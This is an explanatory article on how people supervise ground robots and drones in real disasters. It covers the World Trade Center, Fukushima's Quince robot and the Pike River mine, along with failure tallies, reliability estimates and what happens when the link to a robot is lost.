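# What real disaster robot deployments show about supervising semi-autonomous systems

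## What does it mean to supervise a disaster robot?

Disaster robotics is the use of ground robots, drones and marine vehicles to prepare for, respond to and recover from disasters. Robin Murphy's *Rescue and Disaster Robotics* (2020) defines a disaster as an event that exceeds local resources, such as a flood that draws on provincial and federal help, but not a building fire that the town's own fire department can handle. The robots let people see and act in places they cannot fit into or should not enter. Small robots searched the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001. *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, from the US-based Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), reports that robots have been used in 50 or more disasters. Murphy, a computer scientist and trained responder, has deployed with CRASAR 30 times.

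After the Venezuelan earthquake of 24 June 2026, operators steered snake-shaped robots through the debris, as Gouin-Peyrot (2026) describes in *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres*. Drones also helped Mexican rescuers there save a man who had been under rubble for more than 72 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* (2026).

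A disaster robot's supervisor nearly always works at a distance and knows the scene mainly through the robot's sensors. The supervisor is responsible for what the robot does and what it brings back. People who oversee AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in computer systems) are in a somewhat similar position, so the record of disaster deployments is relevant beyond robotics.

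### The machines and their jobs

The handbook chapter *Search and Rescue Robotics* (Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, 2008) sorts rescue robots by where they move (on the ground, in the air, on the water or under it) and by size. The smallest fit into one or two backpacks with their batteries and controls, so responders can carry them over debris and up ladders soon after a disaster. Two people can carry a mid-sized robot a short distance. The largest need a trailer, so they usually stay at the edge of the damaged area.

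Search means looking for victims or hazards inside a structure, cave or tunnel, quickly and without causing further collapse. Most survivors of urban disasters are found on or near the surface, and only about a fifth come from inside the rubble, although most of the victims are often there. Mapping covers a wider area and shows responders what is left. Inspection brings a camera or laser scanner close to a damaged structure, for instance to judge whether people can safely go in. Manipulation is physical work. In late 2024, for example, a ground robot opened a valve in a burned German chemical plant so that engineers could feed inert gas into a reactor that held explosive gas. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark et al., 2026) describes the mission.

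Drones now do much of the observation at disaster sites. According to *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (Schneider and Wildermuth, 2019), ground robots dominated the field before 2005, but at the time of the paper, only one disaster response with robots since 2011 had not used a drone. That was a South Korean ferry disaster, where responders used an underwater vehicle.

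### The people around the robot

The operator controls or supervises the robot but seldom works alone. A drone crew usually includes a visual observer, who helps the pilot fly safely, and sometimes a data manager. *Robots to the rescue*, a US National Science Foundation article, gives Murphy's rule for flying close to damaged buildings: one person flies, one looks and one acts as safety officer.

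The crew works under an incident commander, who directs the response and needs information to make decisions. At Hurricane Ian in 2022, the commander's requests for aerial data went each morning to the leader of Florida's drone task force, who turned them into missions and assigned those to squads. In the late afternoon, the squads gave their data to data managers for checking and processing. *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres, 2024) describes this chain. US wildfire agencies define similar roles in their job descriptions. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Manager*, from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, calls the manager the "conduit" between the drone crew and incident management. In the group's scheme, a data specialist decides what the final product is and where and when to deliver it.

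*Lessons from robot‐assisted disaster response deployments* (Surmann, Daun and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement with more layers, used in the German Rescue Robotics Center's exercises. One firefighter commands the mission and another leads the ground robot group. Each robot has a safety officer and an operator, who is one of its developers. An assistant in a command vehicle collects incoming information, and a separate unit sets up the radio network.

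Supervision also involves the specialists who use the robot's data. At the German chemical plant, a member of the site's crisis team joined the ground robot's operators, confirmed from the camera picture that they had found the right reactor, and helped them identify the valve. Structural engineers who received drone photographs after Hurricane Katrina found them harder to interpret than they had expected. The person who can steer the robot often can't tell what the picture means, so supervision usually takes several people who must share a view.

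### One search, four ways to run it

A robot's autonomy is the degree to which it can decide on its next action without human intervention. *Telerobotics* (2016), another handbook chapter, describes a spectrum of control that runs from direct manual control to supervisory control, where commands and feedback stay at a very high level. Suppose a fire has damaged a factory and one worker is missing on the upper floor.

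Under teleoperation, the operator steers a ground robot continuously, and the robot does nothing useful while she looks away. She chooses each turn, drives around fallen metal and has to spot the worker in the video herself.

Under supervisory control, the operator sets a goal, such as a point on the map or the whole floor, and the robot drives itself. *Hector UI* (2025) describes an interface for rescue robots that displays the planned path and a list of tasks with their status. The operator can pause or stop the mission at any time, and the software may prompt her to confirm that a shape in the image is a person. To make a change the software does not offer, she has to halt the mission first. Her work depends less on driving skill and more on judging whether the robot is still doing the right thing.

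Directed autonomy suits a team of robots. The robots explore on their own, and the operator assigns tasks or marks areas to search first, such as the workshop where colleagues last saw the missing man. In the system that Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, the robots then bid for each task, and it goes to the one best placed and equipped to do it. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a comparable arrangement, with one supervisor for a group of robots. The challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was a contest in searching tunnels, caves and underground urban sites. At the team's first event, the supervisor told each robot where to go and how to get there. Later, the supervisor's job was to coordinate the group.

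With full autonomy, the robots search the whole floor, mark what they find on a map and return without human intervention. People must still decide to launch them and act on the map. Drones can already fly mapping routes without a pilot's input, but a human supervises and stays on call in case of trouble, as Murphy notes in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* (2019).

Usage of these terms varies. Schneider and Wildermuth treat supervisory control as another name for semi-autonomous operation, in which the machine does part of the task and depends on a person for the rest. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on ground robots in rough terrain, classifies supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation. Operators also switch between modes within a mission, so these labels are better applied to periods of operation than to robots.

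Murphy told an interviewer that her field first assumed all its robots would be autonomous, then found that people and machines had to cooperate because disasters vary so much (Donaldson, *Rescue bots*). In 2019, robots that could search a whole area unaided existed only as experimental systems. By 2021, teams in the DARPA contest had them working underground. But the German valve mission of 2024 relied on teleoperation alone. The team owned a module with mapping and exploration software for that robot, but removed it because the module could not survive the corrosive air and needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up in time. What a robot can do in an exercise is therefore a poor guide to what its operator will be able to use in a real disaster.

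### The supervision loop

In their Hurricane Ian study, Murphy and colleagues divide a mission into initiation, execution and termination. The work of the people in charge can be divided slightly more finely into six steps: set the task, configure the robot, send it, watch it, step in when needed, and check the result. The steps form a loop because the field teams report back, usually at the end of a shift, and the command staff changes the plan in response.

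A mistake made at one step is often discovered only at a later one. At the Kilauea eruption in 2018, a drone that should have climbed and taken pictures hovered instead. The pilot eventually found that the software still had an altitude limit from an earlier flight on the US mainland. Watching the drone revealed this configuration error, but if the drone had flown the route and recorded nothing, only checking the data would have shown it.

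Watching a robot well requires situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defined in 1988 by three levels. EBSCO's *Situational awareness* calls her model the most widely used, despite criticism from some researchers. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* names the levels perception, comprehension and projection, each of which depends on the ones below. Suppose an operator perceives that the radio signal has weakened. She comprehends that a steel wall now stands between the robot and the antenna, projects that a few more metres will cut the link, and stops the robot. If she had seen the signal reading but not understood what it meant, she would have reached only the first level.

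The category of a failure in the loop depends on its effect on the mission. A terminal failure ends the mission without its result, while a non-terminal failure delays or degrades a mission that the team still completes. This distinction comes from a 2005 study of ground robots by Jennifer Carlson and Murphy. Whether a failure is terminal depends on what counts as the result. For the Hurricane Ian missions, success meant delivering the requested data product in the requested time. By that standard, a drone that flies safely and lands undamaged but brings back useless photographs has failed terminally, even though an aviation safety record would show no problem.

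Disasters make every step harder because they create off-normal conditions, which the crew, the robot or the procedures were not prepared for. Murphy identifies two sources of these conditions, which often occur together. One is the emergency itself, which puts people under time pressure and raises the consequences of their actions, even when the task is familiar. At the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, bomb-squad robots opened doors and looked around rooms, much as they do in ordinary service. The other source is novelty in the robot, the mission, the people or their surroundings, as when a drone built to follow vehicles in the desert was used to inspect Fukushima's reactor buildings.

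### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what is known about supervision in real disasters comes from people who were working on the response. Murphy (2024), in *Participant Observer Ethnography in Disaster Robotics*, argues that taking part in the work may be the only practical and ethical way to collect such data during a response. She distinguishes four roles for a researcher. A complete observer only watches, and an observer-as-participant mostly watches but also helps. A participant-as-observer is a working member of the team who openly takes notes. A complete participant conceals the research from colleagues, which Murphy rejects as being like spying. She works as a participant-as-observer and puts the response ahead of her notes when they conflict.

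Murphy's practical argument starts from the fact that disasters are rare, nobody can repeat them, and the life-saving phase lasts between three days and two weeks. Responders have no food, fuel, electricity or bandwidth to spare for visiting scientists. Methods that work for an hour in a laboratory also fail in the field. At Kilauea, an observer asked drone pilots to wear a sensor wristband and press its button at the start and end of each flight. The pilots worked shifts of more than 14 hours, and by the second day the bands were chafing almost everyone's wrists and no pilot had pressed the button consistently. During the 2016 Louisiana floods, pilots given a 15-page survey asked Murphy to fill it in for them so that they could eat.

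The ethical argument concerns who bears the burden of the research. During Hurricane Harvey, visiting drone pilots took motel rooms while county workers and their children slept on office floors. An untrained observer can also get hurt or distract a crew at a bad moment. A true experiment comparing two ways of supervising a robot would also require someone to assign the possibly worse one to a search on which a life might depend.

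Reviewers have objected that participant observation yields qualitative findings without statistical significance. Murphy replies that they rarely dispute the content, and she concedes that the method disappoints when used as a substitute for a quantitative study. Both sides seem right about different uses of the method. A participant's notes can reveal a kind of failure that laboratory researchers would not have thought to test, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often it happens, since the note-taker was busy and had no comparison group. There are also few observers. Schneider and Wildermuth cite a tally of 35 documented deployments, of which CRASAR took part in 15 and analysed nine more. The tally looks old (Murphy put CRASAR's own total at 30 in the same year), but it suggests that much of the record comes from deployments that one group joined or analysed. *Challenges and Research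 Directions* (2025) counts at least 16 disasters with documented operational use of drones.

Researchers can use mission logs to count some errors without getting in a crew's way, because the logs show what the crew had to deliver and whether it did. The logs from Hurricane Ian cover 34 missions over four days, and two of the researchers who analysed them had kept them as data managers. Counts from such logs are a minimum, since a pilot's mistake in flight goes unrecorded if the data still arrives intact. The logs also cannot show why a crew made an error.

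Field reports by the deployment teams give the fullest technical detail, but the teams are judging their own systems. Lichtenfeld and Bark, for example, report the success of a robot that their own university group operated. They are frank about what did not work, including a drone flight inside the building that the crew had to abandon, but a team whose mission achieved nothing has less reason to publish.

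Competitions provide outside scoring. In the DARPA contest, a team earned a point only if it named an object correctly and reported its position to within five metres, and a cap on the number of reports discouraged guessing. But competitions lack the organisation around a real response. Surmann and colleagues reviewed the main ones and found that none placed teams within realistic command structures, and that developers rather than first responders operated the robots in all of them.

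Controlled trials come closest to showing cause and effect. Robinson and colleagues ran 16 search missions totaling ten hours, some with an operator and some with the robots alone, which provides a comparison that field reports lack. But the trial was small, the team was testing its own system, and mannequins stood in for survivors.

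## What have robots done in real disasters, and how often have they failed?

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue was at the World Trade Center in New York, where CRASAR's first members arrived on the evening of 11 September 2001. A group from the University of South Florida operated robots there and archived the video from their cameras, so the evidence is unusually good. Robin Murphy, who led that group, gives a detailed account in *Trial by Fire* (2004), but she is partly judging her own work.

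### The World Trade Center, September 2001

The towers had collapsed almost flat, and rescuers expected any survivors to be in the basement. They needed to see inside the rubble to plan a quick way down. Most openings were less than a metre wide and still hot from burning jet fuel. Fire and later rain spoiled the scent for search dogs. Cameras on poles could see about 2 metres in, and many of these cameras melted in the first hours. Small robots routinely got 5 to 20 metres in.

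Crews used three models on the pile during the rescue phase, which lasted until 21 September. The micro-Tracs and the micro-VGTV, both from the Canadian firm Inuktun, are tracked vehicles the size of a shoebox, meant for inspecting ducts and pipes. A cable supplies their power and carries commands and video. The Solem is a heavier and faster bomb-disposal robot with a radio link. Teams left larger robots behind because they travelled to the site by bus, and a robot had to fit in the luggage bay or on a seat. Federal task forces turned down the Packbot, from the US firm iRobot, because it was obviously an early prototype. Operators tried it unofficially in damaged buildings nearby, but mud on the stairs kept it from climbing all the way up.

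Operators steered all of these robots by hand. Researchers had demonstrated some autonomous functions, but none would run on the machines at the site. The Inuktun robots and the Solem had no interface for computer control except a home-made one for the Inuktuns, which had broken. The Packbot had an onboard computer but no autonomy software. Developers had written programs for its predecessor that could turn the robot upright after a fall, or alert the operator to heat, motion and skin colour, but nobody could easily transfer them to the Packbot. Mapping software needed a laser scanner too big for a shoebox-sized robot. Rescue workers also did not trust full autonomy.

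Fifteen years later, Murphy gave a different kind of reason on the CRASAR website. She wrote that responders prefer teleoperation for almost every task because they are short of time and disasters always bring surprises. They want to see what the robot sees as it happens and change the plan when they notice something. Better sensors and software would remove most of the obstacles of 2001, but not this preference.

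The robots spent very little time in the rubble. Authorities called them out eight times during the rescue phase and used them on four of those shifts, to inspect eight voids. Runs averaged 6 minutes 44 seconds, which would come to about 54 minutes for eight runs, and the longest lasted 24 minutes 40 seconds. On the night of 18 September, a robot team searched for 13 minutes of a 12-hour shift and spent most of the rest waiting. Human search teams often waited just as long because the pile was too dangerous to enter. Opportunities to search were brief, and rescuers walked away several times from robots that were slow to start, so the crews learned to keep them switched on and to deliver a picture within two minutes of a request.

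The robots found no survivors. They found several sets of human remains, and one robot revealed a promising space in a boiler room, which rescue workers then shored up and entered. On the last search of the rescue phase, a robot's camera showed three sets of remains inside a hollow steel beam. The searchers identified only one, although numerous task force members watched the video repeatedly. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape later. Murphy thinks fatigue contributed to the error. She points out that nobody can count errors of this kind, because nobody knows what else was there to find.

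Several things stopped the robots. A piece of metal jammed one track, and heat in a void apparently softened another until it came off. One robot's cable caught on steel reinforcement bars as the robot was coming up from the boiler room, and it stayed there until rescuers fetched it. The team never recovered the Solem robot. Its radio link cut in and out for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds, then failed completely seven minutes into the run, when the robot was on its way back and perhaps 10 metres from the entrance. When the crew pulled on its safety rope, the rope broke.

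Smaller problems took up much of the time the robots did have. Mark Micire, a student in the group, analysed the tapes and found that something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. For about 9% of a run, the robot was stuck on top of debris or in the wrong shape for the terrain. Operators of the Inuktun robots spent about 10% of the time adjusting the headlights, though they knew the camera's automatic brightness correction cancelled out their changes. They said they were trying anything to get a better view. A second person handled the cable and had to pull on it or take the robot's weight more than twice a minute.

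*Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) analysed the same deployment as the first chance to study people working with robots in a real rescue, and drew 17 findings and 11 recommendations from it. The findings cover how the environment affected the crews, the skills that people and robots had and lacked, the search task itself, the social organisation around it, and who needed what information when. The recommendations include studies of how crews organise themselves and how much confidence users have in the robots, as well as interfaces that help an operator perceive. They also include formal models of the state of the robot and the world, and of what someone has already observed. A record of what people had and had not looked at might have prompted a second look inside the steel beam.

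Murphy judges the deployment a success, mainly because the rescue community accepted the robots. She has a point that the usual measure, survivors found, is of little use at a site where survival was so unlikely. But acceptance shows only that rescuers were willing to have the robots along, not how well anyone searched with them.

### Counting failures across disasters

Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* has the largest tally of such deployments. It covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). Murphy told the magazine Emergency Management that the available data showed 13 terminal failures, and that human error was the cause in about 51% of cases. An announcement from her university, Texas A&M's *Robin R. Murphy's Disaster Robotics Available February 2014* (2014), describes robot failures as rare and attributes more than half of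 them to human error.

These numbers are hard to use. The 51% cannot be a share of the 13 failures, since six would be 46% and seven would be 54%. It probably covers a larger set that includes non-terminal failures. We also can't calculate a failure rate per mission from 13 failures in 34 disasters, because one disaster can involve many missions. At Hurricane Michael in 2018, for example, CRASAR flew drones 80 times on 26 missions. If each of the 13 failures happened in a different disaster, robots failed terminally in 38% of the disasters, but the share of missions that failed could still be very small.

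Classifying a failure as human error also requires judgement, because it is not always clear that a person was at fault. Carlson and Murphy separate physical failures from human ones, and divide human failures into mistakes, where a person chooses the wrong action, and slips, where a person attempts the right action but gets it wrong. At the Kilauea eruption, a crew had to fly one mapping mission three times because the drone did not record images correctly on the first two flights. Murphy presumed that the pilot or data manager had made an error in the setup or the data transfer, partly because the problem went away when the crew checked each step more carefully. She allows that the software could have been responsible.

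Murphy takes the 51% as an argument for better design rather than for removing people from the loop. She told the interviewer that when she reviews the failures, she finds that the designer had not given the user the information needed for a better decision. If she is right, an automatic controller working from the same poor information might have failed too. The tally can't show whether removing people would reduce failures, because it includes little experience of autonomous operation. According to the university's announcement, drone pilots switch autonomy off during disasters.

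The tally may be incomplete. The blog iRevolutions, in a review of the book, quotes Murphy's warning that there is "no guarantee that all deployments have been recorded". Even a complete list of failures would not capture lateness, because a ground robot that works perfectly does not count as a failure even if it arrives too late to save anyone. Robots took an average of 6.5 days to come into use after a disaster, but only half a day where the agency in charge owned a robot or already had a partnership with a group that did. Few agencies had either. By Murphy's count in CRASAR's *9/11*, responders had borrowed the robots in 35 of 36 disasters.

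Robots have been used in a growing number of disasters, but experience with the hardest kind of mission, searching rubble, is still very limited. By 2016, Murphy had counted 49 more disasters with robots since the World Trade Center, in 17 countries, and 24 of them involved ground robots. But CRASAR's *East Harlem Building Collapse* lists only eight uses of ground robots for search and rescue in structural collapses from 2001 to 2013.

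### How long does a ground robot run before it breaks down?

Breakdowns are better documented, though much of the data comes from military use and testing rather than disasters. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of ground robot. One study covered the World Trade Center response, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next, was between 6 and 20 hours. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) notes that the figure depends on what counts as a failure.

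In one study, half of the failures came from the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things, while in another, 54% came from the control system. Short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were also common problems, and these directly affect supervision because an operator who loses the video can't supervise the robot.

Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, used more recent data on 15 robots over three years. Reliability had improved, with a mean time between failures of 24 hours. Availability, the share of time a robot is fit to use, was 54%. In two studies that Carlson examined, crews could repair two-thirds of failures in the field. But in another study, 94% of failures halted the robot's task until someone fixed the problem.

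These figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that a robot gets through a mission of length *t* without a breakdown:

P = exp(−*t*/MTBF)

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 6 hours has a probability of exp(−2/6), or about 72%, of completing a two-hour mission without a failure. The table also gives the results for a 12-hour shift of continuous operation.

| MTBF | Two-hour mission | 12-hour shift |
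|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 72% | 14% |
| 20 hours | 90% | 55% |
| 24 hours | 92% | 61% |

All of these figures apply only to robots that work at the start of a mission. If a crew picks a robot at random and it has a 54% chance of being fit to use, the chance that it both starts and completes a two-hour mission is about 50% (0.54 × 0.92). A crew that checks its robots beforehand and brings the ones that work will do better.

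The formula is valid only if the failure rate is constant and the mission resembles the conditions in which the MTBF was measured. A constant rate means that a robot that has already run for ten hours is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just left the workshop, which rules out wear and faulty repairs. Neither assumption is safe in a disaster. Carlson and colleagues warn that the time between failures varied so widely that their averages do not reliably predict future failures. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* proposes a mean time to failure that changes with operating conditions.

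The World Trade Center shift of 18 September shows how wrong the estimate can be. Two Inuktun robots broke down in the same void, each during a search of about six and a half minutes. With an MTBF of 6 hours, the formula gives each robot a less than 2% chance of failing that soon. If the failures were independent, the chance of both happening would be about one in 3,000. Picking out the worst shift afterwards is a little unfair, but the more likely explanation is that the failures were not independent, as both robots were crawling through the same hot debris.

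This affects how much a spare robot helps. If a crew sends two robots with an MTBF of 6 hours on a two-hour mission, the formula gives a 92% chance that at least one finishes, compared with 72% for one robot. If the heat that disables the first is likely to disable the second, most of that gain disappears. A different kind of robot would probably be a better backup than another of the same model.

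### Robots in mines

According to Texas A&M's announcement, rescue robots are used most often in mining disasters. They can work in air that people can't breathe, and sending one in avoids risking a rescuer's life in a second collapse. But if a robot gets stuck, its operator may be hundreds of metres away and unable to free it.

The Crandall Canyon mine in Utah collapsed in August 2007. The disaster killed six miners and then three rescue workers. According to Cleaner's *Deep Reconnaissance* (2008), rescuers had lowered cameras through boreholes and wanted a better view, so Inuktun built a robot to descend a hole about 23 centimetres wide and crawl 300 feet (90 metres) from the bottom. Murphy said in Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse* that the robot got at most seven feet (2 metres) from its point of entry. No other mobile robot made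 it down a borehole there, according to the journalist Larry Greenemeier.

The robot had to slide down a heap of drilling waste and then cross shallow water mixed with drilling fluid. Murphy told the magazine Uncrewed Systems that she normally considers it unethical to take an untried robot to a disaster, because it might make things worse. She made an exception at Crandall Canyon because the manufacturer had only combined existing technology in a new way. This seems reasonable, since the alternative was to send nothing. But the fact that the components worked was little evidence that the combination would cope with mud at the bottom of a borehole, and nobody could test that at the site without risking the mission.

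An explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine on 19 November 2010 killed 29 men. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Commission's Report* notes a lack of information during the police-led response, a problem a robot might have eased. The army sent one into the access tunnel at six in the morning, but water short-circuited it after about 550 metres. Blair Price observed in *Army robot short-circuits* that the mine used high-pressure water to cut coal, but that the risk assessments had apparently not ensured the robot was waterproof. The defence minister replied that the robot could operate in rain but had "effectively" met a waterfall, according to Price's *Second robot gets ready at Pike River*.

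The army sent in a second robot and lost that one too, on 24 November. The team that re-entered the tunnel recovered it almost ten years later, as RNZ's *Pike River Mine robot lost for 10 years finally recovered* (2020) reports. Scoop's *Robot Recovery Brings Us One Step Closer To Truth* carries a statement from the bereaved families, who saw the recovery as proof that people could enter the tunnel and bring out evidence. Price's *Roof fall investigations at Pike River* describes a 2011 attempt with a remotely operated inspection vehicle from an Australian water company, which got much further, to around 1,600 metres in the 2.3-kilometre tunnel, before it also got stuck.

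The causes given for these losses are provisional because they come from press reports and a minister defending his army's equipment. If they are right, the first Pike River failure was largely due to poor preparation. Someone chose to send the robot into a wet mine, though it may well not have been built for a waterfall, as the minister said. Once it was 550 metres in, even an excellent operator could do little to make up for that choice.

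### Venezuela and Guangxi, 2026

Ground robots have not become a routine tool since then. When part of an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, Murphy asked why responders were no better off operationally than 20 years before, according to Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*. The more recent article in Uncrewed Systems still describes the use of ground robots as somewhat ad hoc, often with machines the military has donated.

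The Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026 killed more than 5,000 people and injured 16,740. The snake-shaped robots used there came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Gouin-Peyrot says they are meant to extend what rescuers can see. Murphy had called for snake-like robots in 2004 to get deeper into rubble. Their shape is new compared with the robots of 2001, but they do the same job and are also teleoperated.

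Gouin-Peyrot's article, in a French technology publication, is good evidence that the snake robots were deployed but weak evidence of how well they worked, because it enthusiastically presents them as technology in the service of rescue. To judge whether they did better than the robots at the World Trade Center, we would need to know how long they spent in the rubble, how many people ran each one, how often they broke down, and whether a later check of the video found victims the operators had missed.

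The account of the July 2026 floods in Guangxi, southern China, is more plainly promotional. *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, credits drones with restoring mobile networks and robotic boats with replacing rescuers in dangerous water. China's emergency ministry sent two large Wing Loong drones to act as flying phone masts. Each type can cover about 50 square kilometres, the newspaper reports, and more than 180 users connected through them in the flooded villages of Hengzhou. Volunteers also used dozens of smaller drones to fly food and medicine to cut-off communities.

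The number of users is a modest result, and the coverage area is only a specification. Neither figure shows how many people supervised the drones, whether any links or flights failed, or who kept the volunteers' drones clear of one another and of the government's aircraft. Keeping drones apart can be difficult even for trained crews. At Hurricane Michael, one drone squad entered a mapping area that overlapped its neighbour's, and the two drones were in the same airspace at the same altitude. One squad saw the other drone in time, changed altitude and aborted its mission. Murphy could not tell whether the other squad noticed.

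## What happens when the link to the robot is lost?

The link to a robot carries commands from the operator and returns video and sensor readings from the robot. Either direction can fail while the other still works, and a link often deteriorates for a while before it fails completely, as the Solem robot's did at the World Trade Center.

### How links fail

Concrete and steel absorb radio waves, so a signal that carries hundreds of metres across open ground may not get through a few walls of a reactor building. A signal that does get through may take an indirect route. In *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017) estimated the direction of a transmitter from a ground robot indoors, and the estimate sometimes pointed to a corridor or doorway instead. A robot can therefore lose contact by turning one corner.

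A cable works where walls would block a radio signal, but the robot has to drag it through doors and up stairs. The cable can snag on debris, jam on its reel or break, and the robot can drive over it.

Video needs far more capacity than steering commands, so when a radio link weakens, the picture usually freezes or breaks up first. Delay is harder to notice. If the video arrives half a second late, a robot moving at 1.6 metres per second is 0.8 metres beyond the place the operator sees. If the robot drifts left, the operator steers right, sees no change and steers further right. By the time the video shows her first correction, the robot has turned too far. Her next correction is also late, so the robot swings from side to side. She can avoid this by moving the robot a little, then stopping until the video catches up, but this uses more time and battery power.

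If the operator loses only the video, she can still command the robot but cannot drive it safely. This can happen even when the radio works. In April 2011, steam fogged the camera of a PackBot robot inside a reactor building at Fukushima, according to *運用実績の収集・アーカイブ化*, a deployment archive from Japan's economy ministry (METI). If only the commands fail, she can watch the robot but not control it, and it may keep carrying out the last command it received. If both fail, she no longer knows whether it is moving, stuck or out of power.

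The robot's software can detect when commands can't reach it if the control station sends a signal at regular intervals, even when nobody is steering. It can't detect that video has stopped reaching the control station unless the station reports this back. If the link fails only from the robot to the station, the robot may therefore keep driving when it should stop.

### Quince at Fukushima Daiichi

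The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost its cooling after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, and three reactor cores melted. Two PackBots began measuring radiation in the reactor buildings in mid-April but got no higher than the ground floor. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), needed a robot that could climb the stairs.

Quince is a tracked ground robot that three Japanese institutions developed for surveys after chemical, nuclear and similar disasters. In *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi*, Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues (2012) describe how they prepared it. They first exposed its electronics to gamma rays and concluded that these would last more than 100 hours at 100 milligrays an hour, the dose rate they assumed for the buildings. They couldn't test the radio at Fukushima, so they tested it at Hamaoka, a similar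 plant. The results confirmed their prediction that no robust wireless link would be possible inside, so they added a cable.

The developers had envisaged two robots, one on a cable and another ahead of it on a radio link to the first, but only the wired one went in. With its extra equipment it weighed about 47 kilograms, nearly twice as much as the basic model. TEPCO received it on 20 June 2011, and its operators were to be TEPCO employees who had practised in a laboratory. METI's archive lists six missions by date, counting the two days in September separately.

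| Date (2011) | Reactor building | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Unit 2 | Install a water-level gauge | Failed |
| 8 July | Unit 2 | Sample dust on the upper floors | Completed |
| 26 July | Unit 3 | Measure radiation and film pipes on the second floor | Completed |
| 23 and 24 September | Units 2 and 3 | Measure radiation before the installation of a gas control system | Completed |
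| 20 October | Unit 2 | Measure radiation and temperature on floors one to five | Completed, robot lost |

The first mission failed partly because nobody knew the exact width of the stairs. *Urban Search and Rescue Robots* (Leiß, 2014), a student presentation that summarises a paper by the developers, reports that the landings were smaller than the building's plans showed. Later missions faced overheated motor electronics and staircases blocked by rubble.

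On 20 October, Quince climbed to the top floor of unit 2 and finished its survey there. On the way back, its communication cable failed and it stopped responding on the third floor, where it had measured 40 millisieverts an hour, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. People could not simply walk in and fetch it, because in half an hour at that rate a worker would receive 20 millisieverts, the usual international limit for average annual exposure.

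Accounts of the damage differ. METI's archive records a severed cable, Nuclear Engineering International later wrote that the cable had snagged, and Leiß reports that it jammed in its drum. A jam in the drum would fit with the failure happening on the return trip. A robot only has to let the cable out on the way in, but on the way back it has to wind the cable up without driving over it. Climbing five floors was therefore weak evidence that Quince could get back down.

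The survey succeeded because Quince had sent its readings to TEPCO over the cable before the cable failed, so the failure was not terminal under Carlson and Murphy's definition. But Quince had no other link, and TEPCO lost the robot.

According to Hayashi, in *Japan's Robots*, the developers gave Quince 2 and Quince 3, which went to the plant in February 2012, a fully automatic cable winder and a radio as well as the cable. If the cable broke, a second robot could come close enough to restore contact by radio, and the two would return together. Operators had previously had little means of watching the cable. The new controls, which the magazine described in August 2012, include a camera pointed at the cable winder, a display of how much cable is out and a button that records all the sensor data at once.

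On 27 February 2012, Quince 2 surveyed the top floor of unit 2, the scene of the earlier mission, but other cables at the plant continued to cause problems. In July, a robot called Survey Runner lost its wired link in a basement room of unit 3, although it had an automatic winder for its 400 metres of optical fibre. It had done most of its measurements, but a sound recorder was left behind with it. In November, TEPCO planned to use a wired robot, FRIGO-MA, with a PackBot connected through it by radio and Quince 2 on standby to rescue them. FRIGO-MA's cable winder failed, and the PackBot and Quince 2 did the job without it. METI's archive, which runs to the end of 2012, records no case of one robot rescuing another. The idea was sensible, but these deployments do not show how well it would have worked.

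### An operator's diary

An anonymous contractor with the initials S.H. operated PackBots at the plant and wrote a blog about it, which disappeared in the summer of 2011. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* contains translated extracts. The blog is one man's account and is angry in places, but it describes small practical problems that official reports tend to leave out.

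Operators wore several layers of gloves and a bulky mask, which made it hard to handle a game controller and see the screen. S.H. had to change the robots' radio units in the same gloves. He wrote that the protective clothing also made it harder to think. The controller had separate modes for driving and moving the arm, and he had to switch between them in the middle of a staircase because the arm's position kept the robot from tipping over. When the crew began practising with a 300-metre optical fibre, they also had to keep the robot's tracks off it while reversing up the stairs and turning on narrow landings.

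The crews used robots in pairs so that one could help the other if it had a problem, or serve as a relay. On 23 June, the operators sat in a shielded truck outside unit 3. A network cable connected the truck to the first PackBot, which connected to the second by radio. The operators laid the cable beside the road and protected it with traffic cones. An employee from their company's headquarters got out of another truck, moved the cones and drove over the cable several times while they asked him to stop. The link dropped out two or three times. The cable survived because the ground was soft, but S.H. wrote that they would have lost both robots if it had been severed.

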